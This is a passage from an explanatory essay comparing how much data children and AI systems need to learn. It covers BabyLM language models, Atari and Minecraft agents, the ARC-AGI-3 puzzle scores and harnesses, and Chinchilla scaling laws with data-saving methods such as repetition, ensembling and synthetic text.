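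Such a preference need not come from innate grammar, however. A child who hears "Does Mary who doesn't like her car like her bike?" usually knows who Mary is and what the speaker wants to know, which may be enough to rule out the wrong analysis. Bazin and colleagues therefore argue that results from models trained on human amounts of text haven't refuted the poverty of the stimulus argument, but that the models' failures don't prove that people are born with a universal grammar. Wilcox and other BabyLM organisers (2025) are more positive about the contest. They argue that human-scale text can support robust generalisations about language, though not yet through mechanisms that resemble a child's. The two assessments are compatible if "robust" refers to the common constructions in BLiMP.

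### Adding sight, conversation or a prior

If models fall short because they lack sight, training them on pictures as well as words should help. BabyLM tested this with 50 million words of plain text and 50 million words of captions for 2.9 million images. The organisers' two baseline models averaged 55.8 and 54.7 on the language tasks, almost the same as a GPT-2 trained on text alone, which averaged 55.4. The only team to enter the 2025 picture track scored 49.0. The organisers suspect that the ready-made image features they supplied held entrants back. Captioned photographs are also a poor substitute for what a child sees and hears, which includes people talking about things while using them.

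Vong and colleagues (2024) came closer to that view by training a network on video from one child's head-mounted camera and the speech the child heard. The network learned to match some words with pictures of the things they name. It needed only general-purpose learning methods to do this, and the task involved word meanings, the part of language that was weakest in *Baby Scale*. However, matching nouns to pictures is a small part of knowing a language, and the experiment does not address the nested questions that networks get wrong.

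Conversation has helped models less than one might expect. In the 2025 BabyLM competition, a small model could write stories and learn from the scores a Llama model gave them for coherence, readability and creativity. The winning entry averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, compared with 54.1 for the organisers' interactive baseline and 63.0 for GPT-BERT, which learned from text without interaction. A parent's replies may still matter, because they concern what the child wants and what both can see, and a story's score carries little of that information.

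The remaining option is to give the network a prior before training it on any real language. Tom McCoy and Tom Griffiths did this by training a network on many small artificial languages generated from a chosen set of assumptions, so that it absorbed those assumptions. The network could then learn new patterns from few examples, and some English grammar from ordinary sentences. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) describes a BabyLM entry that also trains on artificial structured data first, then on English, Dutch and Chinese. In both cases the network gains useful assumptions without storing any English sentences, which is the possibility step 2 leaves open.

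### Passing a grammar test is less than a child can do

By about age five, children process grammar much as adults do, and they can also produce their own sentences. The models with the best grammar scores are masked models, which fill in missing words and aren't built to produce sentences from left to right. GPT-2 is built to do that, but it scored 11 points below GPT-BERT when trained on the same number of words.

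Choosing between two sentences is also easier than judging one. Leivada and colleagues (2024) point out that people can recognise an ungrammatical sentence without seeing a correct version. Defenders of paired tests reply that the probability a model gives a sentence depends mostly on its meaning, so only comparing two sentences with nearly the same meaning isolates the effect of grammar. That is a good reason to test models on pairs, but preferring the correct sentence doesn't show that a model can speak.

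The kind of text matters surprisingly little to these scores. A GPT-2 model trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored 61 per cent on BLiMP, and so did one trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues say this suggests that children and language models learn differently, since a good model of a child should be affected by whether it learns from a parent's speech or an encyclopedia. The evidence is mixed, because the mostly spoken text produced better results than Wikipedia on PoSH-Bench. Models also do poorly at using language with other people. Askari and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on 100 million words were much less sensitive than children to the unwritten rules of conversation, such as being relevant and saying neither too much nor too little.

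The largest difference between these models and children may be in how they learn new tasks. For the tests of understanding, BabyLM trains each model on up to 10,000 worked examples per task. The organisers considered putting examples in a prompt instead, but found that models trained on so little text could not reliably learn from them. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the internal circuits behind this ability, called in-context learning, form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, while a Strict model processes about 1.3 billion even with all ten passes through its training text. A ten-year-old who has heard far fewer words than that can learn a card game from a short explanation and a practice hand.

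## How fast people and models learn new games and puzzles

Unfamiliar games test learning speed more directly than text does, because researchers can give a person and a program the same screen and buttons and measure how much play each needs. For years, programs took millions of button presses to learn games that people pick up in minutes. Systems that learn a simulator of the game and practise inside it have since done much better, as have large language models, which, after enormous pretraining, infer the rules from their prompts.

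### Two hours of Atari

Atari 100k is a standard test of how much a program can learn from a little play in each of 26 Atari video games. The program receives the screen images and the game's points as its reward, but no instructions. It gets 100,000 actions per game. Each action lasts four frames, so this is 400,000 frames, or about two hours of play.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to reward. Model-based reinforcement learning adds a learned simulator of the environment. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, describe one of the strongest systems of this kind, which has four main parts, all neural networks:

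- The first turns the screen into a compact list of numbers, called a state.
- The second takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward.
- The third suggests promising actions.
- The fourth estimates how many points will follow from a state.

Before each move, the program picks several candidate actions and uses its simulator to predict what would follow each one. It drops the weaker candidates early, uses the rest of its computation on the better ones, and then plays the best. The search results also serve as training examples for the networks that suggest actions and estimate points.

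The program also learns from its old games more than once. A position it reached early on may have led to few points only because it played badly at the time. It therefore searches again from that position with its current networks and replaces the old estimate with a better one.

EfficientZero V2 beats the human score on 15 of the 26 games. The table shows some of its best and worst results.

| Game | Random play | Person | EfficientZero V2 |
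|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400 |
| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 61,810 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,251 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 |

Researchers usually rescale each game's scores so that random play gets 0 and the human player gets 1. Wang and colleagues report a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, although the scores they list for individual games give a mean of about 2.7 and a median of about 1.2. A few very high scores raise the mean, such as the score of nearly 14 on Breakout.

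The program does worst where rewards are rare. In Private Eye, a player has to search for a long time before earning any points. A program that never finds those points has nothing to learn from, and planning doesn't help because its simulator has had no rewards from which to learn to predict them. People keep exploring anyway, perhaps partly because evolution made novelty rewarding in itself. EfficientZero V2 scored zero in Freeway, but several older programs scored more than 20 with the same amount of play, so a lack of data doesn't explain that failure. On nine of the games, the person beat all nine programs in the comparison.

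Even so, these results show that neural networks don't always need far more practice than people. In fast games that award points often, a network that starts from random parameters can beat a person's score after two hours of practice, though each of these games is a very small environment.

### Learning Minecraft from recordings

Minecraft is a much larger game. To find a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, make better tools and dig deep underground, in a landscape that differs every time. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presented DreamerV3, the first program to collect diamonds from scratch without human examples or a planned sequence of lessons. Every copy the researchers trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, which is about 58 days of continuous play at the game's 20 steps a second. An experienced player takes about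 20 minutes to get a diamond, but that doesn't include the time the player spent learning how.

Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned without playing the game. It was given about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions. It first learned to predict how the picture would change after each action, which gave it a simulator of Minecraft. It then practised inside the simulator and was rewarded for progress. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds after learning only from recorded play. It also did much better than an earlier OpenAI agent that learned from a hundred times as much data.

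With simulated practice, Dreamer 4 outperformed versions that only copied the players in the recordings. Among those versions, one built on the simulator's internal representations did better than both one trained from scratch and one built on Gemma 3, an open Google model. Learning how the game behaves therefore also helped the program choose what to do.

Still, watching one game for 2,500 hours would take up all of a person's waking time for about five months. A program that has gotten a diamond once also may not be able to do so reliably.

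### What people already know when they start

A person starting a new game already knows that ladders are for climbing and that spikes hurt. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this knowledge helps by testing people on versions of a game where they couldn't rely on it. In the original game, the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding enemies and spikes. The altered versions looked different but kept the same layout and solution. The researchers recruited 120 people for each version and told them nothing about the goal.

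| What the researchers changed | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Objects became plain coloured blocks | 4.3 |
| The background looked like ladders and platforms | 4.7 |
| Objects had misleading looks, such as enemies drawn as coins | 6.1 |
| Ladders and platforms no longer resembled one another | 7.6 |
| Decoy blocks hid which things were objects | 7.7 |
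| All the visual cues were missing at once | 20 |

In the last version, players died about 40 times on average and moved almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Several players said they could finish only by memorising the game.

The most general assumptions were the most useful. Players benefited more from assuming that anything that stands out is worth investigating, and that things that look alike behave alike, than from knowing what a key is for. Babies show signs of both assumptions within their first five months, but they can't tell the difference between a cliff and a step they can walk down until about 18 months. The early age suggests that the two assumptions may be inherited, but the experiment can't show which assumptions people inherit and which they learn.

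To check that the altered games were not just harder to see, Dubey and colleagues also trained a reinforcement learning program on smaller versions. Hiding what objects were, or which things were objects, made no significant difference. The program learned more slowly only when similar things stopped looking alike. This is probably because even a program that starts from random parameters has a few priors built into the design of its network, including that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears on the screen.

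By a rough calculation, removing the familiar visual cues cut the human advantage in one small game by about half. People needed about 3,000 inputs to solve the original game and the program about 4 million, or 1,300 times as many. When the researchers replaced the familiar pictures, people needed 6,500 inputs and the ratio fell to about 600. People spent 20 minutes on the hardest version of the larger game, or about 60,000 inputs at 3,000 a minute. The program needed more than sixty times as many for the small game, and no program of the time could solve the larger one.

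The players could still use much of their other prior knowledge. Things still fell down, the left arrow still moved the character left, and the players already knew that a game has a goal. People took about three minutes when the researchers turned gravity sideways, and about as long when they reversed the keys. The researchers also made a version for themselves with no visual cues, reversed gravity and scrambled keys. They found it extremely hard, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. The remaining sixty-fold advantage could therefore come from this other prior knowledge, a better way of learning, or both.

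Priors can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people assumed that a princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward, because it found prizes hidden in the empty space.

### How ARC-AGI-3 counts a learner's actions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that tries to give people and AI systems the same starting knowledge. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and has a few buttons, but no instructions or stated goal. The games rely on what psychologists call core knowledge: objects, simple geometry, basic physics and the idea that some things act with a purpose. They contain no letters, numbers or cultural symbols such as a green light for "go". The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the designers also rejected games that were too similar. Two games were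 probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions.

The score compares how many actions a system takes with how many a person takes. For each level that the system completes,

level score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)².

If the human figure for a level is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25 per cent on that level, and one that takes 50 scores 4 per cent. The test stops a system at five times the human figure, so a solution that needs more actions than that scores nothing. A system that beats the human figure gets a small bonus, up to a limit. Later levels count for more, and the final score is the average over all the games.

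Ten members of the public try each game in ARC-AGI-3, and the human figure for a level is roughly the median among those who complete it. A game qualifies if at least two of the ten finish it, so the statement that people can solve 100 per cent of ARC-AGI-3 does not mean that a typical person would finish every game.

The best system at the launch in March 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 per cent. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, obtained with different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model the game, carries out its actions and controls what it can look back on. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider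 Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI provides.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the near-perfect result to the harness, the software around the model. The harness clearly matters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that the same kind of memory let an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, finish all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

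People playing the game can also remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and a general memory contains no hints about the puzzles. By contrast, one harness written for particular games raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and left it at 0 on another. The Provider Adapter worked across 55 games that ARC Prize keeps private, so its score is reasonable evidence of how quickly Astra learns when it can remember its own reasoning. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies.

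ARC Prize adds that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 per cent of levels. This must refer to the Provider Adapter runs, since a system that did so well on nearly every level couldn't score only 62.7 per cent. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that the new model was the first to reach 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, although users complained of faults. If it used a harness like the Provider Adapter, the gain would be only a tenth of a point.

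The scores are limited evidence of sample efficiency, partly because a company could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that something like this happened with its two earlier tests, intentionally or not. Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the tests' numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the test. The foundation deliberately made ARC-AGI-3's private games unlike the public ones, but outsiders can't inspect Astra's training data to see how many similar games it contains.

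The other limit is that *ARC-AGI-3* counts only moves that affect the game, so a system can reason for any length of time between moves. The test therefore measures sample efficiency but not compute efficiency. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, for puzzles that the designers expect people to finish within about 20 minutes. With the Standard harness, maximum effort cost less than medium effort ($26,098 compared with $48,090), because a model that reasoned more about each move needed fewer moves.

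### Does quick learning in a prompt count?

Astra's parameters don't change while it plays. It learns from what is in its context, as a model does when it picks up an unfamiliar notation from one example. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and made up its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. In effect, it builds a simulator of the game, as EfficientZero V2 does, but writes it as text.

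The case for counting this as human-like efficiency is that people don't start from nothing either. The game with the key and the door took people eleven times longer without familiar visual cues, so much of their apparent fast learning comes from what they learned earlier or inherited. If the count starts when a learner first sees a game, Astra now needs about as little experience as a person does.

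Astra's score does not change the comparison between people and models if we count all the data a person has received since birth and all the data a model has received since its parameters were random. In-context learning seems to depend on vast pretraining, since the BabyLM models could not do it reliably. The score is therefore no evidence that a machine can become generally competent on a child's amount of data, which is the subject of step 3 of the argument.

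The score matters more for the comparison between educated people and pretrained models. Patel argued in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that pretrained models still need vast amounts of expert data for each new skill. Three months after he published it, a model worked out dozens of unfamiliar games without expert demonstrations of them. So pretraining can enable a model to learn some new things quickly, and no exotic learning algorithm seems necessary for that.

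A person can finish one of these puzzle games in a single sitting, but in most jobs an employee keeps learning for months about customers, colleagues and past mistakes. That is far more than fits easily in a prompt, and a model loses what it has learned when the conversation ends unless someone saves it as notes or trains the model on it. *ARC-AGI-3* also argues that current models, unlike people, reason well only in fields that their training covers thoroughly and where a computer can check the answers. Success on short puzzles is weak evidence against that view, because a win in a puzzle game is easy to check.

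### Learning to drive

Driving is the most popular example of the gap. Waymo's fleet has done 350,000 times as much driving as a teenager with 20 hours of practice, and Tesla's has done 16 million times as much. Counting the teenager's earlier waking hours too lowers the ratios to the 80 and 4,000 given above. Most of the apparent gap comes from leaving out the sixteen years the teenager spent learning how things move, what other people are likely to do and how far away a car is.

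Mileage is also a poor measure of how much data a system needed to learn. Waymo's figure is for miles without a human driver, which the cars drove after they were already good enough to be on the road alone. Companies want their cars to drive far better than a teenager does after 20 hours, and they need a great many miles just to measure how often rare accidents happen.

Byrnes accepts that the teenager's earlier life should count, but argues that a machine given as much data would still fall short. He imagines a general learning program that gets the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, followed by 30 hours in a real car with a little instruction. In his view, no existing algorithm could then drive like a person. If one could, somebody would have used it, because that would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

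Knoche, who calculated how much information a child sees, agrees that some ideas are still missing, but he also blames the small computers in cars. The computer in many Teslas has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at half a byte each. The brain has thousands of times as many synapses. Knoche thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with some ordinary additions, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years of driving around the clock would be about 17,500 hours, less than a quarter of the time a sixteen-year-old has been awake. The system would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current computer. Byrnes doesn't think size is the obstacle.

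Nobody has tried either experiment. Byrnes's point about the market is good evidence that there is no well-known recipe that needs little compute, since such a recipe would be worth a lot of money. It is weaker evidence about recipes that need a lot of compute, because a company has little reason to train a driving model too big to run in a car. And if an important algorithm is missing, the driving example doesn't show how much hardware it would need.

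### Whether imagined practice should count

The low figures for EfficientZero V2 and Dreamer 4 include only real play. Byrnes objects to counting this way when comparing machines with people. His example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered board games by playing against itself. He says it practiced for 40 million games, and that this would still be an important fact about how it learned even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had simulated the rest internally.

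By that standard, two hours of Atari is a serious undercount. In simulated robot control, EfficientZero V2 predicts 32 states before each decision. At that rate, 100,000 decisions would involve 3.2 million predicted states, not counting the new searches from old positions. Dreamer 4 did all its trial-and-error practice inside its learned world model.

People also rehearse things in their heads, and this imagined practice should count too, but Byrnes argues that it can't add much. Someone replaying a chess game or an embarrassing conversation pays little attention to the outside world, so the rehearsal mostly replaces new experience, and the total of both is still limited by the length of a life. This would be wrong if the brain ran unconscious simulations much faster than real time, which Byrnes finds implausible, though he has not explained why in detail.

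Whether to count imagined attempts depends on the purpose. A robotics company whose machines break when they fall wants to know how many real attempts a program needs. Someone who wants to know whether machines learn as people do also has to count the imagined attempts, which add to the computation. If a program cuts its real play to a hundredth but imagines a thousand steps for each real step, and each imagined step takes as much computation as a real one did before, its total computation rises about tenfold.

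## How much data a bigger model or more computation can save

Practising inside a learned simulator replaces real experience with computation. Developers of language models can similarly use more computation to save data by training a larger network, going through the same text several times, combining the predictions of several networks, or having a model write extra text. If these methods saved enough data, the brain's size and the amount of processing it does, rather than an unknown learning procedure, might explain why people need so few words.

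### The Chinchilla law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its amount of training data. The best-known one comes from the DeepMind team that built Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next token of text.
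- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, since nobody can always know which word comes next.
- A/N^α is the extra error that comes from the model's limited size.
- B/D^β is the extra error that comes from its limited data.
- A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results of real training runs. The exponents α and β set how quickly each kind of error shrinks.

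In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 245 of the original runs from the colours of a published graph and found that the DeepMind team's fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected values, fitted to 240 of those runs, are E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.3478, B = 2,085 and β = 0.3658. With these constants, Chinchilla's limited size (70 billion parameters) adds 0.081 to its loss, and its limited data (1.4 trillion tokens) adds 0.075.

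### What an infinitely large model would save

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the total computation is C = 6ND. A compute-optimal model splits C between size and data in the way that gives the lowest loss. Starting from such a model, a short derivation gives the data that unlimited size would save:

1. At the best split, making the model 1 per cent larger and the dataset 1 per cent smaller leaves the loss unchanged. The size term falls by α per cent of its value and the data term rises by β per cent of its value, so α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gets the same condition with calculus.
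2. The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two add up to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
3. An infinitely large model has no size term. If it reaches the same loss with a smaller number of tokens, D′, its data term must equal that whole sum: B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
4. Cancelling B and rearranging gives D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

The original exponents, 0.3392 and 0.2849 before rounding, give a saving of 8.5 times. The corrected exponents give a saving of 7.1 times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023) reports a fit to a different collection of web text in which both exponents are 0.353, and this also gives 7.1 times.

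Most of the data saving comes from the first increases in model size beyond the compute-optimal one, and further savings take more and more computation. The table applies the corrected exponents to larger models that reach the same loss as the compute-optimal one.

| Size of the model | Data needed | Training computation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times larger | 1.7 times less | 1.15 times more |
| 10 times larger | 3.5 times less | 2.9 times more |
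| 100 times larger | 5.3 times less | 19 times more |
| Infinitely large | 7.1 times less | infinite |

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel rounds the limit to a factor of about 10 and compares it with a human advantage of thousands to millions. By his count, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens has had 75,000 times as much language as a person. Cutting that data by a factor of 8.5 would still leave the model with nearly 9,000 times as much.

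Patel adds that different constants wouldn't change the nature of this result. That holds for the exponents researchers have measured for ordinary training on text, but not for every value. If both exponents were 0.05, the same formula would give 2²⁰, or about a million.

His figure also assumes a compute-optimal starting point, and many models are far from it. Companies often train a small model on much more text than is optimal because it is cheaper to run afterwards. For example, according to the corrected law, a 34-billion-parameter model trained on 650 billion tokens could match an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 16 trillion. An infinitely large model would need about 91 billion tokens, 175 times fewer than the 8-billion-parameter model. So for small models, a good part of the gap comes from companies' choice to save on running costs. But 91 billion tokens is still more than 450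 times Patel's estimate for a person.

### The brain as a very large network

Patel was answering the popular suggestion that people learn from little data because their brains are so big. The brain has some 100 to 150 trillion synapses. Patel uses a figure of 100 trillion and puts a leading model at 5 trillion parameters, so if each synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is about 20 times the size of the model.

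Knoche gives an evolutionary reason to expect this. An animal's lifespan limits how much it can experience, but evolution could add synapses, though these use more energy. A developer with a fixed amount of computation would do better to train a smaller network on more data, but an animal doesn't have that option. Extra capacity might also let a brain store a single event and use it later, whereas a smaller network needs many examples of a pattern before its parameters reflect it. Knoche also attributes human data efficiency partly to people's prior knowledge and their ability to plan with a model of the world.

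If the Chinchilla law applied to people, the size of their brains would help them surprisingly little. An infinitely large network trained on 200 million tokens would only match a compute-optimal model with about 55 million parameters trained on 1.4 billion tokens. Such a model would be smaller than any version of GPT-2 and couldn't do a person's job. Either people learn in a way the law doesn't describe, as Patel concludes, or the law is inaccurate for networks with so many parameters and so little data.

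### Why the law may fail at the brain's proportions

Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They recommended about 20 tokens per parameter, while a brain with 100 trillion synapses and 200 million tokens of language has one token for every 500,000 synapses. Even in the original experiments, the formula fitted badly where data was scarcest. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, some of which had losses up to 70 per cent higher than other models trained with similar computation. These runs did worse than expected, so they don't support the idea that large networks become unexpectedly efficient when data is scarce.

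Long extrapolations are also risky. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to runs with less computation and used it to predict the losses of runs with more. The predictions got worse as the difference in computation grew.

Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, points out three faults in the formula itself:

- As the amount of data approaches zero, the predicted loss rises without limit, whereas a model that has learned nothing can simply guess at random. With the corrected constants this matters only below a few million tokens, less than a child hears in a year.
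- The formula can't represent overfitting, which happens when a network memorises accidents of its training text instead of patterns that hold elsewhere.
- It doesn't distinguish between reading a billion different tokens once and reading a hundred million ten times.

The last two faults matter more for the brain. The original researchers also used only one training method, tuned for plentiful text, and a method suited to scarce text might give different constants.

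Treating a synapse as a parameter is doubtful too. A language model applies the same parameters at every position in a passage, while a brain needs separate synapses to detect an edge in each part of the visual field, so one parameter may correspond to many synapses. Other features of neurons might shift the estimate in the opposite direction. However, the conversion would hardly matter if the law held. With 100 trillion parameters and 200 million tokens, the size term is below 0.01 and the data term is 1.9, so making the network a hundred times larger or smaller would barely change the total.

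A more basic problem is that the law measures skill at predicting text. Language models already do this better than people, so a model with a low loss may still lack a person's other skills. The saving in learning to reason or plan could be larger or smaller than the 7 or 8.5 times for predicting text.

### Reading the same text again

The original law left out the effect of repeated passes through the training text, called epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training for up to about four epochs was nearly as good as training on the same total amount of fresh text. A developer with a quarter of the text could therefore train almost as good a model with the same computation.

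Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured this more precisely by finding how much fresh text would have lowered the loss as much as the repeats did. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. After eight epochs, each repeated token was worth about 0.65 fresh tokens on average in runs with 300 training tokens per parameter, but nothing in runs with only 5. In the 300-token runs, eight passes over the same text lowered the loss as much as one pass over 5.5 times as much fresh text, but took about 1.4 times as much computation.

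The order of the repeats also matters. Going over each portion of the text several times before moving to the next gave much worse results than going through the whole text repeatedly.

Larger models can make fewer useful passes, or epochs, over a given body of text. Chai and Xiong found that the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. For 500 million tokens of text, they predict that a model with only 164 million parameters, trained for about five epochs, would reach the lowest loss. More computation beyond that point makes the model worse, whether it goes toward more parameters or more epochs.

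*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace et al., 2026) adds an overfitting penalty to the Chinchilla formula to describe the same problem. The model still learns something from repeated tokens, but the penalty grows faster than the ratio of model size to unique text. A network with the brain's ratio of size to data would therefore overfit badly under ordinary training. If the brain's size helps people learn from less data, the brain must also have some way to prevent overfitting.

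### Spending far more computation on a little text

Engineers have found two ways to prevent it, and both let much larger networks benefit from the same text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) used 200 million tokens of web text, Patel's figure for a person's language up to adulthood. With ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after the researchers chose the best number of epochs for each.

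Their first remedy was weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, which makes the network less likely to memorise details. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. Larger models then again did better than smaller ones, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model matched what the ordinary recipe would achieve with 2.09 times as much text. The researchers estimate that an infinitely large model would raise this figure only to 2.29, so even with a recipe designed for scarce text, making the model still larger would help little.

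The second remedy was ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Each model starts from different random parameters and picks up somewhat different patterns. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models matched what would otherwise have taken 3.75 times as much text. The estimated limit for infinitely many infinitely large models is 5.17 times, but this is less reliable than the measured 3.75 because it comes from fitting a curve to the limits of other curves.

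Achieving those savings took a great deal of computation. If each of the five models made 16 passes through the text, as the researchers' rule for ensembles suggests, training took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. By Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates, a developer with plenty of text could use the same computation to train a billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, a hundred times as much text. The final model can still be small. Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model on the original text mixed with text generated by an ensemble of eight such models, and it kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement.

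The same paper reports a much larger data saving, 17.5-fold, for teaching mathematics to Llama 3.2 3B, a Meta model already trained on a huge amount of other text. The table gives the model's average score on three mathematics tests.

| Further training | Mathematics tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.3% |
| Settings from an earlier study | 4 billion | 30.6% |
| Smaller batches | 4 billion | 34.5% |
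| Smaller batches and repeated passes | 4 billion | 35.8% |
| The same, with an ensemble of eight models | 4 billion | 40.6% |
| Settings from the earlier study | 73 billion | 39.2% |

Using smaller batches, so that the model updates its parameters after seeing less text, accounts for 3.9 points of the gain. The researchers didn't make the same change to the model trained on 73 billion tokens. Much of the 17.5-fold saving may therefore reflect poor settings in that comparison model, but the result shows that ordinary tuning can replace a lot of specialist text.

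*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much extra computation can lower the loss when training data is limited to 100 million tokens. An earlier recipe reached its best loss of 3.35 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 28 hours of work for a chip that performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and got worse with more computation. Combining better-tuned weight decay with ensembles gave 3.27 with the same computation and just under 3.20 with ten times more. Weight decay alone eventually stopped helping, but adding models to the ensemble continued to lower the loss. The best way to use a larger computation budget was to train more models, keeping the size of each model and the number of epochs almost fixed.

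### A contest with unlimited computation

NanoGPT Slowrun is a public contest to train a model on 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words, and get the lowest loss on text it hasn't seen, with no limit on training time or computation. In March 2026 the organisers announced a tenfold saving in data (Q Labs, 2026, *NanoGPT Slowrun*). An ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, with 18 billion parameters in total, had matched the loss that a standard model would normally need a billion tokens to reach. A compute-optimal model for a billion tokens would have about 50 million parameters, so the ensemble had roughly 360 times as many.

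The contest calculates savings from a reference curve, which *q0* (Mandal et al., 2026) sets out in full. The reference model's loss is 4.73 with 100 million tokens, 3.37 with 400 million and 3.05 with a billion. An entry that reaches a loss of 3.05 with 100 million tokens therefore counts as ten times more data efficient. The curve uses the best result from only three model sizes, and a better reference recipe would shrink every saving. Kim and colleagues may have measured a smaller saving because they compared their ensembles with a model that had already been trained on its text repeatedly, with well-chosen settings.

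These experiments have come closer to the brain's ratio of synapses to tokens than the original Chinchilla runs did. The winning ensemble had 180 parameters for each token of text. The brain has 500,000 synapses for each token of language, but only about 1,000 for each token from all the senses, if Patel's estimate of 100 billion such tokens is right. The choice of count matters for the size explanation because the contest's tenfold saving would reduce the gap from 75,000-fold to 7,500-fold if only language counts, but from 150-fold to 15-fold if all the senses count.

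A combination of size, heavy computation and rich sensory input could therefore explain much of the difference, although the sensory part is doubtful because blind people learn language well. This explanation would also weaken the case that AGI could run on a home computer, because every large saving in data measured here needed more parameters, more computation or both.

The available evidence suggests that the savings don't grow with the amount of text. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar savings throughout. The fitted curves for the ordinary recipe, stronger weight decay and ensembles all had nearly the same exponent, between 0.23 and 0.24. If that pattern continues, these methods will save a roughly constant factor of data at any scale, and a human-like saving, by a factor of thousands, would require something that changes the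 exponent.

### Training on text and patterns that a computer generates

Synthetic data is another way to trade computation for data. Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, searched a collection of text for pairs of documents on related subjects and trained a model to write one document of each pair when given the other. To do this well, the model has to infer the main idea of the given document and treat it in a different way. The researchers then used the model to write new documents and added these to the training text.

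The researchers trained models with 3 and 6 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens. Models trained with the synthetic documents did better than models that repeated the original text. Their gains in answering questions were up to about 60 per cent as large as the gains from 20 times as much real text. The extra computation went into searching the collection, training the model that wrote the documents and running it. The search also relied on an outside model, whose training data isn't included in the count.

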